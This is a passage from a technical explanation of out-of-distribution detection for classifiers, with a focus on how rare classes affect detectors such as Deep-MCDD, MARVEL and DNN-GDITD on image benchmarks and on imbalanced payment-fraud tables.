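(2πσ_k²)^(−d/2) × exp(−‖f(x) − μ_k‖² / (2σ_k²))

Taking the negative logarithm gives a sum of three terms. One of them, (d/2)·log 2π, is the same for every class, and dropping it leaves the distance function:

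D_k(x) = ‖f(x) − μ_k‖² / (2σ_k²) + d·log σ_k

The fraction measures distance relative to the class's spread. The logarithm adds a constant that is larger for wider classes, because their density is lower near the centre. Points with equal D_k form a sphere around μ_k.

Training also keeps log σ_k at or above zero, so σ_k is at least 1. The stated purpose is to make D_k satisfy the triangle inequality, though squared distances do not generally satisfy it. The constraint is still necessary because, without it, the training loss would have no minimum. If the network placed every row exactly at its class centre, shrinking σ_k towards zero would drive d·log σ_k towards minus infinity.

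Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities, as it did for the Mahalanobis detector. If β_k is how common class k is and b_k = log β_k, then:

P(k | x) = exp(−D_k(x) + b_k) / Σ_j exp(−D_j(x) + b_j)

This is Gaussian discriminant analysis, which assigns a row to a class by comparing how well each class's Gaussian fits it. The formula is a softmax with −D_k(x) + b_k in place of the usual linear raw score. If all the σ_k were equal, the squared length of f(x) would cancel and the boundaries between classes would be linear.

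A network could be trained on these probabilities alone, by minimising −log P(y_i | x_i) for the correct class y_i of each row. But as in any softmax, only the differences between the scores matter, so rows could end up far from every centre. Deep-MCDD therefore adds each row's distance to its own class:

minimise (1/N) Σ_i [ D_{y_i}(x_i) − (1/ν) log P(y_i | x_i) ]

Dongha Lee and colleagues derive the added fitting term from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. They reduce the divergence between the training vectors of class k and the Gaussian with centre μ_k and spread σ_k to the average of D_k over the class plus a constant. Minimising this average fits the Gaussian by maximum likelihood.

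The fitting term does not guarantee a Gaussian shape, although the paper suggests it does, because the term depends only on the average squared distance from the centre. Two tight clumps on opposite sides of the centre can give the same value as a round cloud. The term does keep rows close to the centre. In a plot of handwritten digits with ν = 0.001, which gives the fitting term very little weight, the network separated the classes, but the learned centres did not match the class averages. As ν rose to 1, the centres and averages moved closer together and the classes became compact.

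Here ν only balances the two parts of the loss, whereas in SVDD it limits the share of rows left outside the sphere. On a table of gas-sensor readings, detection changed little for values of ν between 0.01 and 10, but above 100 the network no longer learned to classify properly. Ordinary gradient descent trains the network and all the μ_k, σ_k and b_k together.

After training, the classifier and the detector use the distances differently:

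- predicted class = the k with the largest −D_k(x) + b_k
- novelty score = min over k of D_k(x)

The class bias b_k affects the label but not the novelty score. If the biases match the Mastercard proportions of 85% third-party and 15% first-party fraud, the bias for third-party fraud is higher by log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. Suppose a dispute has a distance of 2 from first-party fraud and 3 from third-party fraud. Its scores are −3.90 and −3.16, so the classifier labels it third-party. Its novelty score is 2, the distance from first-party fraud. With a threshold of 2.5, the detector accepts the dispute because it resembles first-party fraud, even though it lies outside the sphere of third-party fraud, the class it is labeled as. It still makes sense to leave the bias out of the novelty score, because including it would make every row of a rare class look more novel.

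### Two spheres and two points

Suppose class A has its centre at (0, 0) with σ = 1, class B has its centre at (6, 0) with σ = 2, and both have the same number of training rows. With d = 2, the distances are:

- D_A = (distance to A's centre)² / 2
- D_B = (distance to B's centre)² / 8 + 2·log 2, where 2·log 2 is about 1.39

Averaging the two variances, 1 and 4, gives a shared covariance with variance 2.5 in each direction. The corresponding linear softmax has a raw score of 0 for A and 2.4x − 7.2 for B, where x is the horizontal coordinate. Its boundary is the vertical line x = 3, halfway between the centres. The table compares a point on that line with one far to the left.

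| | Point (3, 0) | Point (−20, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance to A, B | 3, 3 | 20, 26 |
| Linear softmax: highest probability | 50% | almost 100% (A) |
| Softmax novelty score | 0.5 | almost 0 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance to A, B | 3.6, 3.6 | 160, 270.4 |
| Deep-MCDD distance D_A | 4.5 | 200 |
| Deep-MCDD distance D_B | 2.5 | 85.9 |
| Deep-MCDD novelty score | 2.5 | 85.9 |

The softmax baseline ranks the distant point (−20, 0) as more familiar than (3, 0), and Deep-MCDD reverses that order. With a threshold of 4, Deep-MCDD's spheres have radii of 2.8 around A and 4.6 around B. It accepts (3, 0), which lies inside B's sphere, and flags (−20, 0), which lies outside both.

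The point (−20, 0) is closer to A's centre than to B's, but it is 20 standard deviations from A and only 13 from B, so B is the nearer Gaussian. The boundary between the two labels is a circle of radius 4.4 around (−2, 0), and every point outside it gets the label B. Deep-MCDD's class probability for B at (−20, 0) is also almost 100%, so its probabilities are as overconfident as those of the linear softmax. The detector flags the point only because it uses the distance itself rather than the class probabilities.

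If the rows follow the two Gaussians, the single threshold leaves 1.8% of A's rows and 7.3% of B's outside their own class's sphere. B's share is σ^d = 4 times A's, and this ratio grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

Spheres can do worse than the softmax baseline. If an unknown class lay halfway between A and B, the baseline would give its rows the highest possible novelty score, while Deep-MCDD with this threshold would accept them.

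### Are closed boundaries better than linear ones?

Dongha Lee and colleagues present the spherical boundary as the main difference between Deep-MCDD and a softmax classifier. But the Mahalanobis detector already has closed boundaries, because the points within a given Mahalanobis distance of a centre form an ellipsoid. It flags (−20, 0) without special training.

On images, some detectors with open boundaries do at least as well. The nearest-neighbour detector divides each feature vector by its length and compares only directions, so its accepted region extends outward without limit. It would accept (−20, 0), because class A has training rows in every direction from the origin. It still beat the Mahalanobis distance on average in Sun and colleagues' tests.

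In *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, Liu and Qin (2024) built a detector from the classifier's linear decision boundaries. It measures the distance from f(x) to the boundary between the predicted class and each other class, averages these distances, and divides the average by the distance from f(x) to the mean of all training vectors. It flags inputs with a low result as out-of-distribution. On CIFAR-10, its FPR95 averaged 31.1%, compared with 33.7% for nearest neighbours, 36.4% for the Mahalanobis distance and 60.8% for the softmax baseline.

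In the two-class example, however, (−20, 0) is 23 units from both the line x = 3 and the overall mean at (3, 0). The ratio is 1, the highest possible value here, so Liu and Qin's detector would treat the point as fully familiar. Image benchmarks are unlikely to expose this weakness because pixel values have a maximum. If a table includes a payment amount with no upper limit, a closed boundary is better for detecting distant rows, but the image results give no reason to prefer one for unfamiliar rows near the known classes.

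Deep-MCDD mainly changes how the network arranges its latent space, whereas the Mahalanobis detector fits Gaussians to the latent vectors after training. According to Dongha Lee and colleagues, softmax training lines up each class along a weight vector, while OOD rows tend to gather near the origin, where they can overlap with known classes. When Lee's team trained a network with a two-dimensional latent space on the gas-sensor table, the classes also had visibly different covariances, although the Mahalanobis detector assumes they are the same. Deep-MCDD trains the network to make each class compact and round, and lets the spread differ between classes.

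They also tested two older methods that classify by distance to a centre but lack the fitting term. Both classified known rows well but detected held-out classes much worse than Deep-MCDD did, even though a threshold on the distance to the nearest centre gives closed boundaries. This suggests that training matters more than the shape of the boundary.

Sun and colleagues' image experiments support the same conclusion. They kept the nearest-neighbour detector and switched the network to supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell from 29.2% to 11.1%, a larger change than they got by replacing Mahalanobis distance with nearest neighbours on the conventionally trained network. The contrastive network also trained for five times as many passes through the data, so the loss function may not account for all of the improvement.

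### Differences that never reach the latent space

A network can ignore a column that does not help tell its known classes apart. If it ignores the column that records whether the parcel arrived, an honest dispute can have the same latent vector as a first-party fraud, and then no choice of centre, radius or neighbour will separate the two.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses the term feature collapse for when a network maps OOD inputs to regions occupied by ID inputs. Accuracy on known classes may not reveal this problem. In *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), two networks performed equally well on an artificial two-class dataset, but one had learned strongly correlated features for both classes.

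Compact classes can make the problem worse. Deep-MCDD's classification term penalises giving every row the same output, but the loss still approaches zero if each class shrinks to a single point, every σ_k is 1 and the points are far apart. The ideal solution therefore discards all variation within a class. Ando (2021), in *Deep Representation Learning with an Information-theoretic Loss*, aims explicitly for this kind of compression, with a loss derived from the principle that a network should keep only what predicts the label. Ando expects compact, widely separated classes to leave more empty space where unknown rows can land. That is plausible, but training includes no unknown rows, so nothing forces them into the gaps.

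One remedy is to limit how much the network may shrink or stretch distances. A bi-Lipschitz constraint requires, for any two rows x and x′:

K_L × input distance(x, x′) ≤ latent distance(x, x′) ≤ K_U × input distance(x, x′)

*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) explains that a lower limit K_L above zero prevents different rows from having the same latent vector. The upper limit K_U prevents small changes in a row from causing large changes in its latent vector.

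For a table, someone has to define the input distance first, and it is not obvious how to weigh a $100 difference in amount against a difference in merchant category. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) mentions the same difficulty for high-dimensional data. The constraint is also limited when the latent space has fewer dimensions than the table. No continuous function can map every point of a 943-dimensional space to a different point in 128 dimensions, although one may do so for the much smaller set of rows that occur in practice.

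Another remedy is to train the network to reconstruct its input from the latent vector. In image experiments in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023), some features that did not help classification still collapsed completely. Bi-Lipschitz constraints did reduce collapse, mostly because of residual connections, which pass a layer's input along with its output. But keeping more information could hurt performance. A network trained on plain digits did worse on coloured digits when it was forced to encode colour.

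Even when the latent space retains the difference, a distance may obscure it. Suppose a known class has 128 independent Gaussian features with a standard deviation of 1, and an unknown class differs only by a shift of 3 in one of them. The deviation in that feature alone would separate the classes with an AUROC of 97%. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up all 128 features, and the random variation in the other 127 reduces the AUROC to about 65%. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) describes the same effect in detectors of objects in photographs. A classifier trained on OOD examples could learn which feature to use, but Li and colleagues note that selecting the right dimensions is difficult without such examples.

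*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) measures this gap by comparing ordinary detectors with an oracle that has access to OOD data. Scaling by Σ⁻¹ is part of the explanation. Li and colleagues had found that detection improved when they moved the covariance towards the identity matrix, which removes the scaling, whereas Kimin Lee and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance worked better than the plain one. Both findings can hold because scaling helps when the unknown class differs in directions where the training rows vary little, and hurts when it differs in directions where they vary a lot. The same work also found a simpler cause of poor scores in one benchmark, whose "OOD" set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised an AUROC from 33% to 91%.

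A detector can also use an earlier layer, where the network has discarded less information. Kimin Lee and colleagues often got better detection from earlier layers than from the last one, and the object-detection study recommends the deepest layer before the layers built specifically for the known classes. With tabular data, the earliest option is to use the input columns directly. A nearest-neighbour detector on the 943 payment features would still include the delivery column, but one informative column among hundreds of irrelevant ones adds very little to the total distance.

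## How rare classes distort detection: analysis and image experiments

A class can be rare because it has few training rows, or because other classes have many more. Having few rows makes the class's centre and spread hard to estimate. Having a small share of the data lowers the probabilities the classifier gives the class, however many rows it has. First-party fraud is the rare class in the payment table but has about 11,500 rows, so its small share may distort a detector's scores, but a shortage of rows hardly can. In a hospital table with 20 cases of one disease and 2,000 of another, the rarer disease has both problems.

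### Uncertain centres and spreads

Suppose the latent vectors of a class have d independent features, each with variance σ². The average of n rows has variance σ²/n in each feature, so its squared distance from the true centre averages dσ²/n. With d = 128 and σ = 1, the average squared distance is 6.4 for 20 rows and 0.064 for 2,000.

The error in the estimated centre makes training rows look too close and new rows look too far away. Each training row pulls the average towards itself, so its squared distance from the estimated centre averages dσ²(1 − 1/n). A new row isn't included in that average, so its squared distance averages dσ²(1 + 1/n). The last column of the table uses a threshold of 155.4, which 5% of new rows would exceed if the centre were known exactly.

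| Training rows in the class | Squared error of the centre | Average squared distance, training rows | Average squared distance, new rows | New rows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.6 | 102.4 | 153.6 | 45% |
| 20 | 6.4 | 121.6 | 134.4 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.64 | 127.4 | 128.6 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 0.064 | 127.9 | 128.1 | 5% |

Choosing a separate threshold for the rare class from its own training rows can make detection worse. With 20 rows, a threshold that each training row has a 5% chance of exceeding flags 21% of new rows. The gap may be wider in a neural network, because training also moves the training rows' latent vectors towards their centre.

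Estimating the spread in every direction takes even more data. A covariance matrix computed from n rows and their own average describes variation in at most n − 1 directions, so 20 rows leave at least 109 of the 128 directions with no measured variance. The matrix then has no inverse. The usual pseudo-inverse ignores those directions, so the detector accepts unknown rows that differ from the class only there. Adding a small constant to every variance, the other common fix, has the opposite effect. With a constant of 0.01, a new row's ordinary variation adds about 100 to the squared distance in each of those directions, so the detector flags practically every new row of the class.

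The Mahalanobis detector avoids this by using a shared covariance, but that covariance mostly describes the common classes. With 2,000 common rows and 20 rare ones, the common class supplies 99% of the data. If the common class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the rare class has 2, a new rare row has an average squared distance of about 520 from the centre of its class, against 124 for a common row. If the rare class has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, its average is only 34, and the detector accepts unknown rows well outside the class.

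Deep-MCDD estimates one spread σ_k per class. Twenty rows with 128 features provide 2,560 numbers for that estimate, so it can be fairly accurate if the class is equally spread in every direction. The centre remains as uncertain as before. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) point out in *MARVEL* that the latent vectors of rare classes also tend to lean towards the directions of common ones, a problem the algebra leaves out.

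A nearest-neighbour detector doesn't estimate class centres, but it needs a value of k that suits every class. If a rare class has 8 training rows, the 10th nearest neighbour of any new row in that class must belong to another class, so at k = 10 the novelty score measures the gap between two classes. Lowering k only partly helps, because the detector estimates the density of the whole training set, and that density is low in a rare class even at its centre. If the latent vectors vary in ten independent directions, a class with a hundredth as many rows as another has nearest neighbours about 1.6 times as far away.

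### Two errors with a common source

A class's small share of the training data directly lowers its softmax probability. Suppose a dispute's features are three times as likely under first-party fraud as under third-party fraud. If the two frauds were equally common, Bayes' rule would give a 75% probability of first-party fraud. With shares of 15% and 85%, that probability falls to 35%, so the classifier labels the dispute third-party with 65% confidence. A dispute whose features favour third-party fraud by the same factor of three is labelled third-party with 94% confidence. The softmax novelty scores are 0.35 and 0.06, although each dispute fits its own class equally well.

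Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, looked for the resulting errors in images. They used CIFAR10-LT, a "long-tailed" version of CIFAR-10, meaning that it has a few common classes and many rare ones. Its most common class has 5,000 training images and its rarest has 50. For each of three detectors, they set the threshold to flag 95% of the unfamiliar images. The familiar images that the detectors wrongly flagged tended to come from rare classes, and the classifier tended to assign common classes to the unfamiliar images that the detectors wrongly accepted. The correctly handled images showed no such pattern.

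To explain both errors, Liu and colleagues compare an ordinary detector with an ideal one for balanced data. Let P(i | x) be the probability that x is in-distribution, P(y | x, i) the classifier's probability for class y, and P(y) the share of class y in the training data. If all K classes were equally common, the first probability would become:

P_bal(i | x) = β(x) × P(i | x), where β(x) = Σ_y γ_y(x) × P(y | x, i) / P(y)

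The factor γ_y(x) is 1/K times a ratio that compares how likely x is within class y in the balanced and the imbalanced data. If each class has the same distribution in both, γ is 1/K. With the two fraud shares, a row the classifier calls first-party with 90% probability has β = ½ × (0.9/0.15 + 0.1/0.85) = 3.06. A row it calls third-party with 90% probability has β = 0.86. The correction makes the first row look more familiar and the second slightly less so, which counteracts both errors.

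However, the formula cannot be exact, because it can give probabilities above 1. If P(i | x) is 0.4 for the first row, the corrected probability is 1.22. The proof assumes that the overall density of x stays the same when the class shares change, which is not generally true. If each class keeps its own distribution and the proportion of OOD rows stays fixed, then by Bayes' rule, β multiplies the odds of being in-distribution rather than the probability. Odds of 0.4 to 0.6 then become about 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. The two versions nearly agree when both probabilities are small, and both move the score in the same direction.

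Liu and colleagues used the correction during training. They added an output for the in-distribution score and a layer that learned γ, and they penalized the network whenever the corrected probability exceeded 1. After training, the detector needs only the added output. On CIFAR10-LT, the AUROC was 90.1% without the correction, 89.8% with a constant γ, 92.0% when the network learned one γ per class, and 92.2% when γ could also vary between images.

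The version closest to the simple theory therefore did not help in training. The learned γ was higher for common classes, which partly undoes the division by P(y). Liu and colleagues suggest that a network overestimates how likely an image is within a rare class when it has seen only a narrow sample of that class. The extra layer may also have helped simply by making training more flexible, and the experiments do not rule this out. Applying a constant γ to a finished detector without retraining raised the AUROC by only 0.3 points.

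This kind of correction also has an advantage on the benchmark because the CIFAR test sets contain equal numbers of images per class. A class with 50 training images therefore counts as much as one with 5,000. If 85% of the frauds that reach a deployed detector are third-party, an accurate uncorrected P(i | x) gives the best AUROC for that mix of rows. A company may still want the correction because it cares more about the rare class, but it should expect more errors on the common one.

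### Replacing the uniform distribution with the class shares

The softmax baseline gives its highest novelty score to a row with equal probabilities for every class. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, argue that this is the wrong reference point for a classifier trained on imbalanced data. If the features of OOD inputs are independent of the known labels, they carry no information about those labels, so the best prediction for each class is its share of the training data. The corrected baseline measures how far a prediction rises above those shares:

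familiarity score = max over classes y of (softmax probability of y − P(y))

This corrects the faulty ranking for the idealised in-context model. A distant row with predicted probabilities of 85% for third-party fraud and 15% for first-party fraud now scores 0, the lowest possible familiarity. A first-party fraud that the classifier identifies with 80% confidence scores 0.65.

With only two classes, though, the correction creates a new problem. A third-party fraud can score at most 0.15, which is 100% minus the class's 85% share. A third-party fraud with 99% confidence scores 0.14, while an undecided row, with 60% confidence for third-party and 40% for first-party, scores 0.25. The detector would therefore flag the clear case of the common class before the undecided one. With a thousand classes, even a common class has a small share, so the limit hardly matters.

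Jiang and colleagues tested the idea with a thousand classes. They drew seven training sets of increasing imbalance from ImageNet, trained a network on each, and used four other image collections as OOD data. They also compared balanced and imbalanced training sets with the same total number of images. The detectors did worse with the imbalanced sets, so a smaller training set cannot explain the decline.

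They replaced the uniform distribution with the class shares in scores that use it, such as GradNorm, which measures how strongly the gap between the network's prediction and the uniform distribution responds to small changes in the network's weights. They weighted other scores by one minus the cosine similarity between the prediction and the class shares. These scores include ODIN, the method of Liang, Li and Srikant, which adds a temperature and a small change to the input to the softmax baseline. The table shows the average AUROC on the most imbalanced training set.

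| Score | Original | With class shares |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 60.0% | 60.7% |
| ODIN | 60.7% | 77.7% |
| GradNorm | 71.3% | 76.1% |

The formula above thus improved the softmax baseline by less than one point, whereas weighting the baseline by the cosine term raised it to 64.1%. Among the original scores, the softmax baseline fell from 66.4% on the least imbalanced of the seven training sets to 60.0% on the most imbalanced, while GradNorm rose from 68.5% to 71.3%. The Mahalanobis distance stayed at about 55%, which is so close to guessing even with mild imbalance that the experiment is weak evidence of how much uncertain centres and covariances harm it.

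Jiang and colleagues also divided the known classes by size. When the OOD images were photographs of places, the correction raised GradNorm's AUROC from 71.6% to 78.5% for classes with fewer than 20 training images, but lowered it from 68.9% to 61.7% for classes with more than 100. Rare classes also improved and common classes worsened on a second collection of scenes. On the other two collections, both groups improved. The correction can therefore hurt detection for common classes, as the two-class example predicts, even when there are a thousand classes.

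The independence assumption is plausible for inputs unrelated to any known class. It fails for near-OOD rows, such as an honest dispute that the classifier confidently labels first-party fraud because of the shipping address. The correction makes that row look more familiar, as it does other rows confidently assigned to rare classes, whether or not the prediction is right.

### Training with outliers

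Training the network on some unfamiliar inputs is a more direct way to separate such inputs from rare classes. Outlier exposure, the method of *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, uses a large auxiliary set of images from outside the known classes. On these images, the loss penalises any departure from equal probabilities across the known classes. The detector still scores inputs by their highest softmax probability.

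Most methods for imbalanced data build on this. PASCL adds a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same rare class together in latent space and pushes them away from outliers. COCL gives outliers their own class, so the network no longer has to spread their probability evenly over the known classes. It also uses separate loss terms for rare and common classes. *EAT*, by Wei, Wang and Zhang, uses several outlier classes, because a varied collection of outliers is hard to fit into one. It uses 30 for CIFAR100-LT, a hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR10-LT. The network assigns each unlabelled outlier to the outlier class to which it currently gives the highest probability, and the total probability of all the outlier classes is the novelty score. *EAT* also pastes parts of rare-class images onto outlier images, so that the network has to recognise the object rather than its usual background.

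*Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with a network pretrained on a different, larger image collection. The table gives AUROC, with the first row from Liu and colleagues and the others from Udayangani and colleagues. In both CIFAR datasets, the most common class is 100 times the size of the rarest (an imbalance ratio of 100).

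| Method | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline, no outliers | 72.3% | 61.0% | 53.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 89.8% | 72.9% | 66.3% |
| PASCL | 91.0% | 73.3% | 68.0% |
| EAT | 92.9% | 75.5% | 69.8% |
| COCL | 93.3% | 78.3% | 69.9% |
| Pretrained, nearest neighbours | 90.2% | 72.6% | 70.7% |
| Pretrained, Mahalanobis distance | 92.9% | 74.9% | 68.9% |
| Pretrained, softmax baseline | 94.1% | 79.0% | 72.3% |
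| Pretrained, graph method | 97.4% | 85.1% | 74.8% |

On CIFAR10-LT, the outliers improve on the plain baseline by 17 points, and COCL's special treatment of rare classes adds another 3.5. Pretraining followed by the ordinary softmax baseline does slightly better than any of the three specialised methods on all three datasets. The comparison is not entirely even, since pretraining supplies a lot of extra data, but it suggests that better features for rare classes matter at least as much as a better rule for separating them from outliers.

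The graph method in the last row connects each image to its nearest neighbours in the pretrained latent space and mixes their features. This helps only if the neighbours are good. With a network trained from scratch on CIFAR10-LT, adding the graph lowered the AUROC from 89.8% to 84.3%. The method also builds its test graphs from familiar and unfamiliar test images together, so an image's score depends on which other images are in its graph. That would be awkward for a service that has to judge payment disputes one at a time.

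Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, refined the separate treatment of rare and common classes. One loss term makes each rare class compact and pushes it away from the outliers, because detectors tend to flag examples from rare classes as outliers. Another pushes the outliers away from the common classes, because detectors tend to mistake outliers for members of those classes. A temperature that varies with class size and training progress controls the strength of these pushes and pulls. For the first three quarters of training, the method selects a mixture of outliers, including some that resemble rare classes and some that resemble common ones. After that, it selects only outliers that don't resemble one group more than the other.

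At an imbalance ratio of 100, the method reached 93.5% on CIFAR10-LT and 76.1% on CIFAR100-LT, compared with 92.1% and 74.7% for the best competitor on each. On CIFAR100-LT, a network with only an added outlier class reached 73.9%. The basic loss terms for rare and common classes raised this to 74.2%, and the adjusted temperature and selected outliers supplied the rest of the gain. On ImageNet-LT, the method reached 78.9%. SOFL, an older method that has outlier classes but does not account for imbalance, came second with 76.2%, ahead of PASCL, EAT and COCL.

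Results for the same method can differ between laboratories by more than these gains. Energy-based outlier exposure, a standard baseline that scores inputs by combining all the raw class scores, has an AUROC of 64.8% on ImageNet-LT in Liu and colleagues' results and 75.6% in Feng and colleagues'. An improvement of two or three points over baselines from the same laboratory is therefore weak evidence that a method would outperform them elsewhere. Another method, *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025), suppresses the few latent features to which the network's output is most sensitive, and reportedly improved detection on CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 50.

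### Modelling each class by its direction

The length of a latent vector tends to grow with the number of training images in its class, which gives common classes an advantage. MARVEL therefore divides each vector by its length and describes each class by a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a round Gaussian on the surface of a sphere. For a vector z of length one, its density is:

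C_d(κ_c) × exp(κ_c μ_cᵀz)

Here μ_c is the central direction of class c, κ_c measures how tightly the class clusters around it, and C_d(κ_c) is the normalising constant that makes the total probability one. Anudeep and Sundaresan use log C_d(κ_c) − log C_d(‖κ_c μ_c + z‖) as the raw score, which measures how much the normalising constant changes when z joins the class. They do not use the density itself because, with the same κ for every class, it would compare only angles and give linear boundaries. Their score gives curved boundaries when the classes are loose and approaches the cosine similarity μ_cᵀz as κ_c grows.

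Three copies of the classifier share one network and differ in how strongly they protect rare classes. In training, each copy adds τ × log(P(c)/P(y)) to the raw score of every wrong class c, where y is the correct class and τ is 0, 1 or 2. With the fraud shares and τ = 1, this adds 1.73 to the third-party score when the correct class is first-party fraud, so the network learns to give first-party fraud a higher score. A fourth classifier only separates known images from outliers. The novelty score averages its output with the probability that the other three assign to an added outlier class.

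Anudeep and Sundaresan trained the system on photographs of retinas, images of skin lesions and microscope images of bowel tissue, with an imbalance ratio of 50. The outliers were everyday photographs from a hundred ImageNet classes. Averaged over five kinds of unfamiliar input, the system's AUROC was 91.1% for retinas, 87.2% for skin lesions and 90.5% for bowel tissue, compared with 87.4%, 82.3% and 83.1% for the best competitor on each dataset.

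These averages combine very different results for near-OOD and far-OOD images. On everyday photographs from another collection, the AUROC was practically 100%, which is unsurprising because the detectors had been trained on similar photographs. On diseases and tissue types held out of training, it was 59.9% for retinas (against 58.7% for the best competitor), 54.0% for skin (against 53.4%) and 69.2% for bowel tissue (against 62.5%). The skin result is barely better than guessing. These held-out results are the most relevant to tabular data, where a similar test would hold out a class from the table.

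MARVEL's largest advertised gain also depends on which method it is compared with. On bowel tissue, its average FPR95 (here the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted) was 36.9 points lower than EAT's and 15.6 points lower than COCL's.

Anudeep and Sundaresan also replaced their novelty score with distances computed in the same network. Nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 70% to 72% and the Mahalanobis distance 68% to 73%, compared with 85% to 92% for a softmax-based score. This gap fits the expectation that distances are unreliable for rare classes, but the network had also learned to separate outliers through its class probabilities, which favours the softmax score regardless of imbalance. There is no balanced version of the experiment, so it is unclear how well the distances would perform without imbalance.

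### What carries over to tables

The algebra for centres, covariances and neighbours applies to any list of numbers, including a row's latent vector or its standardised columns. The corrections for class shares also work on tables, because they need only the class counts and the classifier's probabilities. But tables often have two or three classes, and one may hold most of the rows. Subtracting the shares penalises the common class most in that case, which is the main risk. Directional classes and margins for rare classes don't depend on images either, although a concentration κ_c estimated from a handful of rows is uncertain for the same reason a variance is.

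Auxiliary outliers are much harder to obtain. Wei and colleagues used 300,000 unrelated images for CIFAR and 517,711 for ImageNet-LT. Any photograph can be resized to fit an image classifier, but there is no comparable stock of unrelated rows with the payment table's 943 columns. A company could use old records of a type it chose not to model, which would train the detector to recognize that type. But they might not help with a type of dispute nobody has seen yet, just as everyday photographs did little for held-out diseases.

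Liu and colleagues used generated outliers instead of real ones in a comparison with Jiang and colleagues' method, and reached an average AUROC of 79.5% against its 76.6%. A generator for tabular data would still have to place outliers just outside a rare class whose edge is uncertain. If it placed them too close, the detector would learn to flag the rare class itself.

Pasting parts of one image onto another has no safe equivalent for tabular data either. An image of a horse still shows a horse if the background changes, but a dispute that combines the amount from one row with the merchant from another may be impossible or belong to a different class. Pretraining on images works because most photographs share edges, textures and shapes. Columns from different tables have less in common, so pretrained tabular models may not match the strong results of pretrained image networks.

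### Oversampling the rare class

Oversampling, a common remedy for imbalanced tables, adds copies or variants of rare rows to the training data, which changes the class shares that the classifier learns. If first-party and third-party fraud appear equally often in training, the two disputes in the earlier example both get 75% for their own class, and the softmax baseline gives them the same score. Giving rare rows more weight in the loss has a similar effect. After either change, Jiang and colleagues' correction should use the shares used in training, because subtracting the original ones would correct for the imbalance twice.

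Copying rare rows adds no information about where the class lies. Twenty rows copied a hundred times have the same average, and the squared error of that average is still 6.4. Copying also changes what a nearest-neighbour detector measures. If each of 8 rare rows appears a hundred times, the 10th nearest neighbour of a new rare row is usually another copy of the nearest one. The detector then accepts more rare rows, but it relies on single training rows that may be mislabelled or unusual.

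SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates variants of rare rows instead of copies, placing each synthetic row at a random point on the line between a rare row and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class. Points between two rows tend to lie closer to the centre than the rows themselves. With 20 original rows in 128 dimensions, and random pairs as an approximation to nearest neighbours, the synthetic rows have an average squared distance of about 79 from the estimated centre, compared with 134 for new genuine rows. A sphere fitted to the enlarged class would therefore be far too small, and the detector would flag most of the genuine rare rows. Fitting the sphere to the original rows alone avoids this particular error.

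In image experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained one network with a loss that requires wider margins around rare classes, and another with oversampling that pastes rare-class images onto backgrounds from common classes. Compared with ordinary training, the wider margins improved detection and the oversampling made it worse, although it was meant to improve classification of rare classes. Pasted images differ from SMOTE rows, so SMOTE may affect detection on tabular data differently. A team that oversamples should measure detection separately from accuracy, using real rare-class rows that were not used to create the synthetic ones.

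## A detector designed for imbalanced tables: DNN-GDITD step by step

DNN-GDITD (Deep Neural Network-based Gaussian Descriptor for Imbalanced Tabular Data), which Chudasama and colleagues published in September 2024, is the most direct attempt so far to handle rare classes and unfamiliar rows in tables with one method. Unlike oversampling, it leaves the training rows unchanged and changes what the network learns from them.

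DNN-GDITD keeps Deep-MCDD's basic design, with one spherical Gaussian per class in the latent space and the same distance D_i to each class. It adds a built-in rule for flagging out-of-distribution rows and two losses meant for imbalanced data. The calculations below use the paper's printed formulas, which may differ from the team's code.

### One score per class

For class i with spread σ_i, the score of a row x is:

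ζ_i(x) = σ_i − D_i(x), where D_i(x) = ‖f(x) − μ_i‖² / (2σ_i²) + d·log σ_i

The detector flags a row as OOD when every ζ_i is negative, so nobody has to choose a threshold after training. Chudasama and colleagues describe σ_i as the radius of the class. They want the detector to accept a row only with very high confidence, because accepting an unfamiliar row can cause harm in fraud detection or medicine.

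In the earlier example with two latent features, class A has σ = 1 and class B has σ = 2. The point halfway between the centres has distances of 4.5 to A and 2.5 to B. Its scores are therefore −3.5 and −0.5, and the detector flags it. A row at A's centre scores 1 for A, and a row at B's centre scores 0.61 for B, so the detector accepts both. But if the rows follow the two Gaussians, 37% of A's rows and 54% of B's fall outside their own class's sphere.

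### What the four losses reward

DNN-GDITD trains the network on the sum of four losses:

- The pull loss rewards a small distance between each row and its own class. It plays the same role as the fitting term in Deep-MCDD.
- The score loss rewards a score of zero or more for the row's own class and negative scores for all the others.
- EFL1, a focal loss, uses the reciprocal distances 1/D_i and rewards rows for being closer to their own class than to the others.
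- EFL2, another focal loss, uses the scores ζ_i and rewards a wide gap between the row's own class and the others.

Chudasama and colleagues combine the losses because none is enough on its own. A row with scores of −10 for its own class and −50 for the other satisfies EFL2, but the detector would flag it. The score loss corrects this. EFL1 can be low for a row far from every centre if its own centre is much nearer than the others, and the pull loss draws such rows towards their own centre. The score loss alone does not make the classes compact.

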